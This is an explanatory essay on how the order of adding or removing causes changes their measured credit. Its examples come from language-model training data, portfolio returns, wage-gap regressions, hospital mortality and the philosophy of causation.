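# How the order of fitting or removing causes decides which one gets the credit

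## How the order of adding or removing causes changes their credit

Attribution divides an outcome among its causes. A fund manager may want to know which decisions earned last year's return, or an AI researcher may want to know which part of a model's training led to some behaviour. The usual method is to add or remove one cause and measure how much the outcome changes. This works well when each cause makes the same difference regardless of what else is present. But when causes overlap or only work together, a cause's measured share depends on which others are already present, so it depends on the order in which the analyst adds or removes them. Two analysts with the same data and correct arithmetic can therefore credit different causes.

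Much of the evidence comes from language models, computer programs that learn to produce text from very large numbers of examples. Developers train them in stages. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses a huge amount of general text and produces the base model. Fine-tuning is any later training, on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). The trained network is a stack of layers that process the text in turn. Each layer usually has several attention heads, small components that carry information from one place in the text to another. In an ablation, researchers switch off or replace a component to see what changes. They also use the word for leaving a step out of a method.

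### One behaviour, two data sources

Suppose a developer finds an unwanted behaviour in a model and suspects two sources of training data, A and B. The developer trains four copies of the model, identical except for the data, and runs the same tests on each. In this invented example, the behaviour appears in 2% of tests with neither source, 30% with only A, 26% with only B, and 34% with both mixed together in a single stage. An experiment that tries every combination of causes being present or absent is called a factorial design.

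Together the two sources raise the rate by 32 percentage points, but the credit each gets depends on which is added first. Adding A to the model with neither source raises the rate from 2% to 30%, so A gets 28 points, or seven-eighths of the increase. Adding B then raises the rate to 34%, so B gets 4. If B is added first, it gets 24 points, or three-quarters of the increase, and A gets the remaining 8.

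Both calculations use the same four models. They differ in the reference state, the condition in which the analyst holds the other causes while varying one. A contributes 28 points on its own, when B is absent, and 8 points when B is present. Both figures are correct. The developer's current mixture contains both sources, so dropping A would reduce the behaviour by only 8 points, and it would still appear in 26% of tests. A developer who tried dropping each source in turn, but never both together, might well conclude that neither mattered.

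### The interaction

Some notation makes the pattern easier to see. Write v(S) for the outcome when the set S of causes is present, so that v(none) = 2, v(A) = 30, v(B) = 26 and v(AB) = 34. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

Here the interaction is 34 − 30 − 26 + 2 = −20 percentage points. If the effects of the two sources had added up, the model with both would have shown the behaviour in 2 + 28 + 24 = 54% of tests, not 34%. Medical statisticians use the same formula for trials of two treatments, as in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, where a result of zero means no additive interaction.

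Removing a cause first always gives it the same contribution as adding it last, because both compare the same two models. If the analyst removes A from the full set before removing B, A's contribution is v(AB) − v(B). If the analyst starts with B and adds A last, A's contribution is again v(AB) − v(B). Whether removed first or added last, A contributes 8 and B contributes 4.

Next, subtract what A contributes when added first from what it contributes when added last:

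[v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(none)] = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The right-hand side is the interaction. It stays the same if A and B swap places, so moving from first to last changes each cause's credit by the same amount. A's credit falls from 28 to 8 and B's from 24 to 4, a drop of 20 each. A cause gets less credit by coming last if the interaction is negative, and more if it is positive.

| Order of analysis | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
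|---|---|---|---|
| Add A, then B | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Add B, then A | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Remove A, then B | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Remove B, then A | 28 | 4 | 32 |

The four procedures in the table give only two sets of answers, because removing B and then A retraces the steps of adding A and then B. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, point out the same equivalence for investment returns, where firms use both versions under different names. They also note that order makes no difference if and only if the effects are additive.

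In one of their examples, the order makes little difference. A portfolio that simply tracked its benchmark would have returned 6.4%. Changing only the split between countries gives 5.2%, changing only the choice of stocks gives 9.4%, and doing both gives 8.3%. The interaction is 8.3 − 5.2 − 9.4 + 6.4 = 0.1, so the country decision lowered the return by 1.2 points if the analyst adds it first and by 1.1 points if the analyst adds it last.

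An analyst can also treat every cause alike instead of choosing an order, but then the credits no longer sum to the total. In the invented example, adding each source on its own to the bare model gives 28 + 24 = 52 points, 20 more than the true total of 32. Removing each on its own from the full model gives 8 + 4 = 12 points, 20 fewer than the true total. Moehle and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a share portfolio with seven optional features. Switching on each feature on its own mostly overstated its contribution, and leaving out only that feature mostly understated it.

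*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing and electrical engineering, lists two standard designs for an ablation study. One removes a single component from the finished system and takes the resulting change in performance as that component's contribution. The other starts from a baseline and adds components one at a time. Both are reasonable, but on the invented model a team using the removal design would report 8 points for A, and a team that added A first to the baseline would report 28. If both reports said only "ablation", a reader could not tell why the results differed.

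The number of combinations and orders grows quickly as causes are added. Three causes have eight combinations and six orders, and each group of causes can have its own interaction. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, separates finding all the interactions from dividing them among individual causes. The results for all the combinations determine the interactions exactly, but dividing them requires a further rule, such as averaging each cause's contribution over all the orders, which gives its Shapley value.

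Removing a cause first still gives it the same credit as adding it last, however many causes there are. The gap between its credit when added first and when added last becomes the sum of every interaction it takes part in. With three causes, the gap for A is the sum of its interaction with B, its interaction with C, and a three-way term. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so with three or more causes a gap of zero no longer proves that a cause acts independently.

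Jansma ran a simplified climate model with all 16,384 combinations of 14 influences on temperature and measured warming above a 2°C threshold, added up over the years to 2100. The effects of adding each influence alone came to 108.85 degree-years in total, while all 14 together produced 141.30. Interactions between the influences account for the remaining 23% of that total. An influence too weak to cross the threshold by itself can still add to the warming above it once others have crossed it.

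### When the first cause gets the credit

The interaction in the invented example was negative because the two sources overlapped, and either one alone produced most of the effect. Such causes are redundant. Jointly necessary causes are the opposite, because they produce the outcome only together. With the outcome scored from 0 to 1, purely redundant causes give v(none) = 0 and v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1, an interaction of −1. Purely jointly necessary causes give v(none) = v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1, an interaction of +1. The causes in each pair can be either added or removed, which gives four cases.

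| | Adding causes one after another | Removing causes one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant causes | The first added gets all the credit, the second none | The first removed gets none, the second all |
| Jointly necessary causes | The first added gets none, the second all | The first removed gets all the credit, the second none |

The first cause therefore gets the credit in two of the four cases, when an analyst adds redundant causes or removes jointly necessary ones. In the other two, the last cause gets it. Analysts who have mostly seen the first cause get the credit when overlapping causes are added may take this for a general rule and then misread ablations. If two attention heads can each do a job, switching off one has almost no effect, because the other still does it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) documents such backup heads in the small language model GPT-2, a case of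 what researchers call self-repair.

Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, used the patterns in the "adding" column of the table to test how variables interact. They added input variables to a predictive model in many random orders, recorded how much each one reduced the error, and plotted the results pair by pair. When variables were redundant, only the first one added made much difference. When variables mattered only as a product, the error fell substantially only once both were in the model. Order made no difference for independent variables. When the target was a product of three variables, the first two added did very little, and the improvement came with the third, whichever it was. The datasets were artificial, with the right answer known in advance, so the results show that the patterns are recognisable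 but give little evidence of how often real causes fit them so cleanly.

Real causes usually have some effect alone and a further effect together. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use lung cancer risks of 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking only, 0.67% with asbestos only and 4.51% with both. The interaction is 4.51 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.12 = +3.01 percentage points. The exposure counted last gets credit for this interaction, so smoking adds 0.83 points if the analyst counts it first and 3.84 if last, while asbestos adds 0.55 first and 3.56 last.

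An interaction of +3.01 is a net figure, so it does not mean that every case beyond the separate effects needed both exposures. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, as Luo and colleagues assume, the interaction is the share of people who need both exposures to get cancer minus the share for whom either is enough. Adding asbestos after smoking adds cases among people who get cancer only from asbestos and people who need both exposures. Adding asbestos first adds cases among the same asbestos-only group and people for whom either exposure is enough. The interaction is the effect of adding asbestos after smoking minus the effect of adding it first, so the asbestos-only group cancels out.

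The same reasoning applies to the invented model if we count tests instead of people and assume that neither data source ever suppresses the behaviour. The four rates then imply that the sources were redundant in 20% to 24% of tests, meaning either alone would have been enough, and jointly necessary in at most 4%.

### Points or multiples

The comparisons so far measure effects in percentage points. An analyst could also measure how many times a cause multiplies the risk, and this can change which position gives the cause more credit, even with the same four risks. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 7.9 when it comes first (0.95 ÷ 0.12) and by about 6.7 when it comes last (4.51 ÷ 0.67). Smoking therefore gets more credit when it comes first, not last as it did in percentage points.

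*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that if a gene and an environment have additive effects on one scale, any non-linear change of scale will create an interaction, given enough data to detect it. Some interactions survive every change of scale, for instance when a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Some change of scale could in principle remove the −20 interaction in the invented example, but switching to the multiplicative scale does not. On that scale, there is no interaction if v(AB) × v(none) ÷ (v(A) × v(B)) equals 1. Here it is about 0.09, so the two sources together still fall far short of their separate effects combined. A claim that a cause "contributes more when added first" should still come with its unit.

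### The order of analysis and the order of events

So far, "first" has meant first in the order of analysis, which is the sequence in which someone adds or removes causes in a calculation or a set of tests. Changing this order changes how much credit each cause gets, but it doesn't change the system itself. The order of events is the sequence in which the causes acted, and changing it can produce a different system.

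The same data and the same amount of training can produce different models if the order changes. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number that starts at 0. Training on A moves the number halfway from its current value to 10, and training on B moves it halfway to 0. Training on A and then B moves it to 5 and then back to 2.5. Training on B first leaves it at 0, and training on A then moves it to 5.

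Language models have billions of such numbers, but the mechanism is similar. Training on a source nudges the numbers in whatever direction reduces the error on that source, and the first source has already shifted the point from which the second one starts. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) describes the second task as stepping from ground that the first has moved. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the size of the discrepancy for one small step on each source. It is approximately

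η² × (H(B)g(A) − H(A)g(B))

where η is the size of the step, g is the direction and steepness of the error on a source, and H is how fast that steepness changes as the model moves. In the toy case the formula gives exactly the difference of 2.5 between the two results. Sweeney used it to predict which of two orders would leave a model better at a third task. The prediction was right in 98.1% of trials with one step of instruction training per source, and in 73.1% with twenty, so the effect of order has a structure that partly survives longer training.

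It is less clear how much the order of events matters in practice. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) pretrained models of several sizes on one fixed set of text samples, either shuffled or sorted by a linguistic score. Sorting by the variety of verbs improved accuracy on one kind of grammar question by about 9 points on average, and in a small model, reversing that order lost much of the overall advantage. But the gain on those questions disappeared in models with 410 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. Sorting also brought computer code, scientific abstracts and web pages into training at different times, so verb variety may not have caused the gains.

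Experiments that vary timing often vary something else too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced safety data, such as rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. The later starts gave the safest base models under ordinary text generation. But a model that starts later also sees less safety data in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

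The order in which causes act can be the reverse of the order in which an analysis adds them. Suppose the developer trains on A in one stage and B in the next. Testing the model after each stage gives A's contribution when added first and B's when added last, with almost no extra work. The developer could also train a new model on B alone and compare it with the one trained on both. The difference is A's contribution when added last, even though A acted first. That comparison takes another training run, which for a large model may be expensive enough that nobody does it. If the developer also reversed the stages, v(AB) might differ between the two orders of events, and each order would need its own analysis.

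Analysts sometimes credit causes in the order they occurred. One version of the portfolio method in Moehle and colleagues credits the country decision first because managers often make it before they pick stocks. This gives the earlier decision its full solo effect and assigns the whole interaction to the later one. That matters little when the interaction is 0.1, but the same convention would move 20 points between A and B in the invented example.

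## Correlated variables in regression: the first one entered takes the shared part

In the experiment with data sources A and B, the developer tried every combination once, so whether a model had A was unrelated to whether it had B, and order mattered only because of the interaction. In existing records, explanatory variables are usually correlated. For example, workers with more schooling tend to hold different jobs and to have fewer years of experience at a given age. The order in which an analyst enters correlated variables can change the credit each one gets, even if their effects add up exactly.

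The usual tool is linear regression, which predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of explanatory variables. The weights, called coefficients, minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. A variable's coefficient is the predicted difference in y between two cases that differ by one unit in that variable and match on all the others.

The variance of y is its average squared distance from its mean. The variance explained by a regression is the variance of y minus the variance of the prediction errors, and R² is the explained share of the total. Statistical software often reports sums of squares, which are these variances multiplied by the number of observations. Sequential (Type I) sums of squares are calculated by entering the variables one at a time and crediting each with the increase in explained variance at its step. The main alternative credits each variable with the increase it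 brings when it enters last. Software usually labels this Type III, and Type II is the same if the regression has no interaction terms.

### Equal effects, unequal credit

Let y = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. There is no random error and no interaction, and both true coefficients are 1. The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

Suppose x1 enters first. A case with one more unit of x1 has, on average, 0.8 more units of x2, so the regression on x1 alone has a coefficient of 1.8. The variance of its predictions is 1.8² = 3.24, or 90% of the total. When x2 enters, it adds only the part of itself that x1 could not predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or 10% of the total. If x2 enters first, the shares are reversed.

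Entering each variable last treats the two equally but credits each with only 0.36. The remaining 2.88, or 80% of the variance, is the shared part. This method credits it to neither variable, while the sequential method credits all of it to whichever variable enters first.

Applying the interaction formula to explained variance gives 3.6 − 3.24 − 3.24 + 0 = −2.88. The result is negative because x1 and x2 are redundant as predictors, since knowing one tells the analyst a lot about the other. It does not show that they are redundant as causes, because one more unit of x1 adds exactly one unit to y whatever the value of x2.

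For any correlation r, the first variable's share in this example is (1 + r)/2 and the second's is (1 − r)/2. With r = 0, each gets half in either order. With a negative correlation, the second variable gets the larger share. If r = −0.8, the variance of y is only 0.4, and the first variable explains 10% of it and the second 90%. High values of x1 then usually come with low values of x2, so each hides the other's effect until both are in the regression. An analyst who screened the variables one at a time might drop both. Averaging the credit over the two orders would give each variable half whatever the correlation, but this remedy also has critics.

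### Adding controls to a wage gap

Analysts often care about one coefficient rather than the total variance. To study the gender pay gap, for example, an analyst might regress wages on gender alone, then add controls such as education and experience in sequence and track how the gender coefficient changes. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, identified two reasons for doing this. Some researchers want to check that the coefficient is robust. Others want to explain the gap, and credit each control with the change in the coefficient when it is added. Gelbach pointed out that when the added controls are correlated with one another, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added.

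His own example was the gap between black and white wages in the United States, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys bibliography's summary of a 2009 draft. *How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for the statistics package PyFixest, applies his method to the gap between men's and women's wages, using 4,165 US wage records from 1976 to 1982. Men earned 0.474 log points more than women, or about 61% more. With all six controls in the regression, the gap is 0.410. The controls therefore account for 0.064 log points, which have to be divided among them.

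| Control | Credit with ethnicity entered last | Credit with ethnicity entered first | Credit by Gelbach's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
| Experience | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Industry | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Year | −0.004 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Ethnicity | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

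The other five controls enter in the same order in both sequences. Moving ethnicity from last to first raises its share of the explained gap from about a third to about 60%. Education goes from having no effect to widening the gap.

Gelbach's solution starts from the omitted-variable formula, which compares a "short" regression with a "long" one that has more controls. The formula is much older than his paper. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces a special case to Ronald Fisher in 1925. With one variable of interest x1 and one control x2, it uses three regressions:

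long: y = β1x1 + β2x2 + error

short: y = γx1 + error

control on the variable of interest: x2 = δx1 + remainder

Substituting the third line into the first gives y = (β1 + δβ2)x1 plus terms uncorrelated with x1. The short coefficient is therefore γ = β1 + δβ2. In the example with equal effects, γ = 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

With several controls, the change from the short coefficient to the long one is exactly the sum of one such product for each control. Gelbach takes each product as that control's contribution. The factor δ comes from regressing the control on the variable of interest alone, and β comes from the full regression, so neither depends on the order in which the controls are entered.

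The two sequences differ on ethnicity, which the dataset records as African American or other. The share of men in the "other" category is about 17 percentage points higher than the share of women, so δ is about 0.17. In the full regression, being in that category is associated with 0.133 log points more pay, so ethnicity contributes about 0.17 × 0.133 = 0.023 to the gender gap. When ethnicity enters first, its coefficient is 0.227 because it also picks up differences in education and the other controls, and its contribution is about 0.17 × 0.227 = 0.038. Once education enters, the ethnicity coefficient drops to 0.141 and the gender gap rises from 0.436 to 0.450, so education appears to widen the gap in that sequence.

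By Gelbach's method, calendar year accounts for none of the change in the gender coefficient, because the proportion of men in the data is the same every year. Yet adding year changes the coefficient slightly in both sequences. Wages rose over the period while the workers gained experience, so before year is added, the experience coefficients absorb some of the general rise in wages. Adding year shrinks them, and the step-by-step method attributes the resulting change in the gender coefficient to year. This is probably also why experience gets about 0.05 in both sequences but only 0.039 by Gelbach's method.

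### What Gelbach's figures depend on

Gelbach's method doesn't depend on the order of entry because it always measures each control's link with pay after accounting for all the other controls, and its link with gender after accounting for none of them. The credit a control receives therefore isn't the credit it would get from being added first or last, or an average of the two.

The result still depends on which controls are in the full regression. For example, the same dataset includes union membership, and adding it could change the coefficients on all the other controls, and therefore every contribution in the last column of the table. This leaves researchers a lot of discretion. The economist Bellemare describes Lenz and Sahn's analysis of articles in the *American Journal of Political Science*. In almost 40% of the observational studies they examined, the researchers reached statistical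 significance by adjusting which covariates they included. Gelbach's method would divide the change in the coefficient consistently for any of those choices, but readers can't use it to determine which choice was right.

It also doesn't establish what caused the gap. The omitted-variable formula is arithmetic and holds whether or not the coefficients measure causal effects. The 0.133 for ethnicity may reflect discrimination, differences in local labour markets, or other things the dataset doesn't record. The 17-point difference in δ probably has more to do with which men and women are in the sample than with how employers set pay.

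If employers steer women away from some jobs, occupation is one of the ways gender affects pay, and controlling for it removes part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure. Occupation's contribution here is negative because the women in the sample were more likely to hold white-collar jobs, which paid more, so the pay gap between men and women in the same kind of job is wider than the raw gap. Which gap is the right measure of unequal treatment depends on how people came to hold those jobs.

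### Choosing a reference group

The wage regressions above use the same coefficient on each control for men and women, so they cannot show whether a year of experience raises men's pay more than women's. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method in labour economics since 1973, fits a separate regression for each group. It then splits the gap into an "explained" part, due to differences in the groups' characteristics, and an "unexplained" part, due to differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. Gelbach notes that his decomposition includes this one as a special case.

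To calculate the explained part, the analyst multiplies the difference in average characteristics by a set of coefficients, and has to choose whose. For groups H and K with one characteristic, averages μ and coefficients β, the two options are:

with H as reference: explained part = (μH − μK) × βH

with K as reference: explained part = (μH − μK) × βK

They differ by (μH − μK)(βH − βK). This is an interaction, meaning that the same difference in characteristics matters more in one group than in the other. The order dependence therefore has the same source as in the A and B experiment, and it would remain even if all the characteristics were uncorrelated. The choice of reference group determines the order. With K as reference, the analyst starts from K and changes its characteristics to those of H before changing the coefficients. With H as reference, the analyst changes the coefficients first.

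Economists have known since the method was introduced that the two versions give different numbers. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two versions can also lead to different conclusions. They used intensive care records, with death in hospital as the outcome and routine measurements at admission as the characteristics. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women.

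| Order of analysis | Credit to admission measurements (explained) | Credit to how measurements relate to death (unexplained) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements first (women as reference) | +2.1 | +1.4 | 3.5 |
| Measurements last (men as reference) | −0.7 | +4.2 | 3.5 |

Men appear to have arrived in a more dangerous condition when women are the reference, but their condition seems to have been slightly in their favour when men are the reference. The sign changes because several measurements, including heart rate, had coefficients of opposite sign for the two sexes.

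The evidence of a reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. The +2.1 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the −0.7 and the overall gap of 3.5 are not. A cautious analyst would say that one version supports a difference in patients' condition and the other gives no support either way. The decision whether to investigate what happens to men before they reach hospital would still depend on which version the analyst used.

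Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, and they counted the change as statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2 of those. Signs changed more often with more flexible models. With TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables of data, they changed in 76 subsets, and the change was significant in 19 of those. All the subsets come from one dataset, so these counts are a poor guide to how often the problem arises elsewhere. Sign changes were rare in the group's analysis of US Census data.

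The researchers proved that even with unlimited data, the explained part would change sign in half of all cases if the coefficients for each group could independently take any value in a fixed range with equal probability. Real coefficients don't vary that way, because something that raises the risk of death in men usually raises it in women too. In the hospital data, the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 linear analyses.

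Some researchers avoid the choice by pooling the two groups into a single reference, but there are many ways to pool them. Averaging the two answers would give +0.7 in the hospital example, which hides that they point in opposite directions. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both answers, which takes almost no extra work because the analyst has already fitted both regressions.

Nonlinear models add a further choice, the order in which to replace coefficients. *Explaining the Decline of Child Mortality in 44 Developing Countries* (2020) uses a probit model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability along an S-shaped curve. It divides the unexplained part among individual coefficients by replacing one period's coefficients with the other's in eight steps, which have 40,320 possible orders. The order generally matters because each replacement moves the prediction to a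 different point on the curve, where the next replacement has a larger or smaller effect.

### Explained variance and the effect of an intervention

A variable can explain a lot of variance but have little to do with the analyst's question. In the wage data, adding education to gender raises R² from 0.106 to 0.260, yet education accounts for almost none of the gender gap, because the men and women had nearly the same amount of schooling. Ethnicity accounts for much more of the gap but adds only 1.5 percentage points of explained variance if it enters first, and 0.5 if it enters last.

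In the earlier example, y = x1 + x2, the effect of changing x1 directly depends on why x1 and x2 are correlated. If a third factor influences both, raising x1 by one unit leaves x2 unchanged and raises y by 1. If x1 causes x2, the same change also raises x2 by 0.8, so y rises by 1.8. The variances and correlations are identical in the two cases, so no way of dividing the explained variance can distinguish them.

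An intervention could also reduce the variance of y by holding x1 at the same value for everyone. If x1 causes x2, this reduces the variance from 3.6 to 0.36. The drop of 3.24 equals the credit x1 gets when it enters first, which is a good reason to use sequential sums of squares when the analyst knows the causal order. If a third factor causes both x1 and x2, the variance falls only to 1. That drop of 2.6 matches neither the 3.24 that x1 gets by entering first nor the 0.36 it gets by entering last.

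Explained variance also depends on how much each variable varies in the data. Halving the spread of x1 while keeping the correlation at 0.8 lowers its share when entered last from 10% to about 4%, though one more unit of x1 still adds one unit to y if x2 stays fixed. In a sample where everyone had the same x1, its share would be zero. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a related objection in 1974 to using the analysis of variance to divide a trait between genes and environment.

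## Backup causes and jointly necessary causes: can credit be divided at all?

Lewontin's objection applied to single events as well as to variance. He thought that when causes interact to produce an event, nobody can say how much of it each one produced. Philosophers usually start with the simpler question of whether something was a cause at all, but even that is hard to answer when a backup cause would have produced the event anyway.

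The standard starting point is the counterfactual test, under which C caused E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. Lawyers call it the "but-for" test, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it its best-known modern form in 1973. A cause passes if removing it first, with everything else in place, changes the outcome.

### Two matches and two rocks

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If the forest burns down only when both matches are lit, each match passes the but-for test, because the forest would not have burned down without it. If one match is enough, neither passes, because the other would have burned the forest down anyway, even though nothing else started the fire. This second case is overdetermination, in which two causes act together and either would have been sufficient.

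The two matches do pass the test as a pair. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks hit a window at the same moment, each throw is a cause of the window's breaking, not just the two throws collectively.

In preemption, one cause acts and thereby stops a backup from acting. The usual example appears in Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy throws a split second earlier, so her rock shatters the bottle and Billy's flies through empty air. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, but almost everyone agrees that she broke it and he didn't.

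A factorial experiment on the throws would not reveal whether one rock hit the bottle first or both hit it together. In either case, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws, if Billy throws or if both do, and stays whole if neither does. An observer can only distinguish the cases by looking at what happened between the throws and the shattering. The same is true of backup attention heads, which might contribute all along or only after other heads are ablated.

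Lewis tried to handle preemption by tracing chains of dependence. Suppose Billy sees Suzy throw her rock and so doesn't throw his. From then on, the shattering of the bottle depends on Suzy's rock being in flight, and the rock's flight depends on her throw. This chain connects her throw to the shattering even though the shattering doesn't depend on the throw directly. But if both children throw, Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits the bottle. The bottle would have broken even if Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, so the shattering doesn't depend on that flight and the chain is incomplete.

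Hall uses an example from the philosopher Steve Yablo to reject the reply that, without Suzy, the bottle would have broken slightly later, which would have been a different event. In the example, Billy's rock carries a computer and an engine, and would have broken the bottle at the same time and in the same way if Suzy's throw had been at all different. Her throw therefore makes no difference even to the details, but it still breaks the bottle.

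### Holding other facts fixed

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to run the counterfactual test while holding some other facts fixed. The simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An event, or a set of events, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. For some choice of other facts (possibly none), the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different and those facts had stayed as they actually were.
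3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

To apply this to the bottle, the analyst needs to include the hits as well as the throws:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle and it survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

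The 2005 definition is more permissive because the analyst may also imagine other facts being different. If one match is unlit, the fire depends on the other, so each match counts as a cause even when either is enough. Similarly, if Suzy doesn't throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw. But the definition also requires the bottle to shatter when other facts are restored to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition, because if Suzy doesn't throw and his rock misses, as it actually did, the bottle stays whole.

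| Case | But-for test | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches needed | Each match is a cause | Each match is a cause | Each match is a cause |
| Either match enough | Neither match is a cause | Each match is a cause | The pair is the cause, and each match is part of it |
| Suzy's rock arrives first | Neither throw is a cause | Only Suzy's throw is a cause | Only Suzy's throw is a cause |

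These verdicts depend on which variables the analyst includes. In a model without variables for the two hits, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, so neither definition distinguishes them. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it shifts the debate to which model better describes the situation.

The definitions also give only a yes or no. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern extended the approach to degrees of responsibility. A person's degree is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person's action decisive. Each arsonist gets 1/2 if one match is enough, and 1 if the fire needs both. In a vote won by 11 to 0, each voter gets 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result. These degrees are not shares of a total, because they can add up to more than 1. The sum is about 1.8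 for the 11 voters, and 2 for the two arsonists if the fire needs both matches.

Hall doubts that a single definition could cover every case. In another of his stories, Billy is a fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy plane hundreds of miles from Suzy's bomber. The enemy would otherwise have shot Suzy down, so her bombing raid depends on Billy's shot, although no physical process connects the two. Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Billy's shot did not help to produce the raid, even though the raid depended on it. Removing a cause and measuring the change tests only for dependence, so it would miss the role of Suzy's rock, which produced a shattering that would have happened anyway.

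### The wall and the range of conditions

Lewontin's argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) is about amounts and has four steps.

Whether credit for a single event can be divided depends on how its causes combine. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd, because every part of the wall needed both men. Lewontin thinks a person's height is like this second wall, so it makes no sense to credit some inches to genes and the rest to environment.

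He then argues that scientists avoid the problem by asking instead how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. The analysis of variance answers this question, but the question is about deviations from an average, not about what made any one person tall.

Third, the answer holds only for the range of genes and environments in the population sampled. Genes may explain little of the variance because they hardly affect the trait or because everyone in the population has the same ones, and the variance shares would look the same in both cases.

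An invented example, based on one of Lewontin's diagrams, shows how large the effect can be. One plant variety grows to 14 cm at 10°C and 16 cm at 30°C. Another grows to 10 cm and 20 cm at the same temperatures. Each variety's height rises linearly between those temperatures. A researcher grows equal numbers of both varieties, half of each at 10°C and half at 30°C.

| Temperatures sampled | Variance due to variety | Variance due to temperature | Variance due to interaction |
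|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C and 30°C | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 10°C and 15°C | 73% | 18% | 8% |

The plants respond to temperature in the same way in both experiments. Variety appears not to matter over the wide range, because the varieties have the same average height there, but it appears to matter most over the narrow range.

Lewontin concludes that such shares can't show what an intervention would do. In the narrow-range experiment, temperature accounts for 18% of the variance, yet keeping all the plants at 10°C would raise the variance from about 3.1 to 4, because the varieties differ more at 10°C than at 15°C. Similarly, even if genes account for all the variance in a human trait today, a new treatment could still change the trait completely.

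Lewontin allows an exception when the effects of genes and environment add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the analysis can recover it. But the percentages still depend on how much each cause varies. In the regression example with y = x1 + x2, the effects were additive, yet halving the spread of x1 changed its share of the variance. Additivity may also be uncommon. Lewontin plotted older data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the lines for different genotypes crossed.

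### When apportioning works

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, begins with a case in which credit can be divided, a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law the electrical one. The two forces have the same units and add together, and neither changes when the other is present. A physicist can therefore work out which contributed more to this one particle's acceleration without comparing it with other particles. No comparable law gives the number of inches that genes alone would contribute to one person's height.

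Even in physics, separate contributions don't always give sensible percentages. If electricity pushes a particle up with a force of 4 units and gravity pulls it down with 3, the net force is 1 unit upward, so electricity's share is 400% and gravity's is −300%. Reporting the two forces is clearer.

The best reply to Lewontin is that contributions can be measured without being counted as separate units. Northcott, in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool but proposes a better measure, which compares the outcome at the cause's actual level with the outcome at a stated alternative level while other conditions stay the same.

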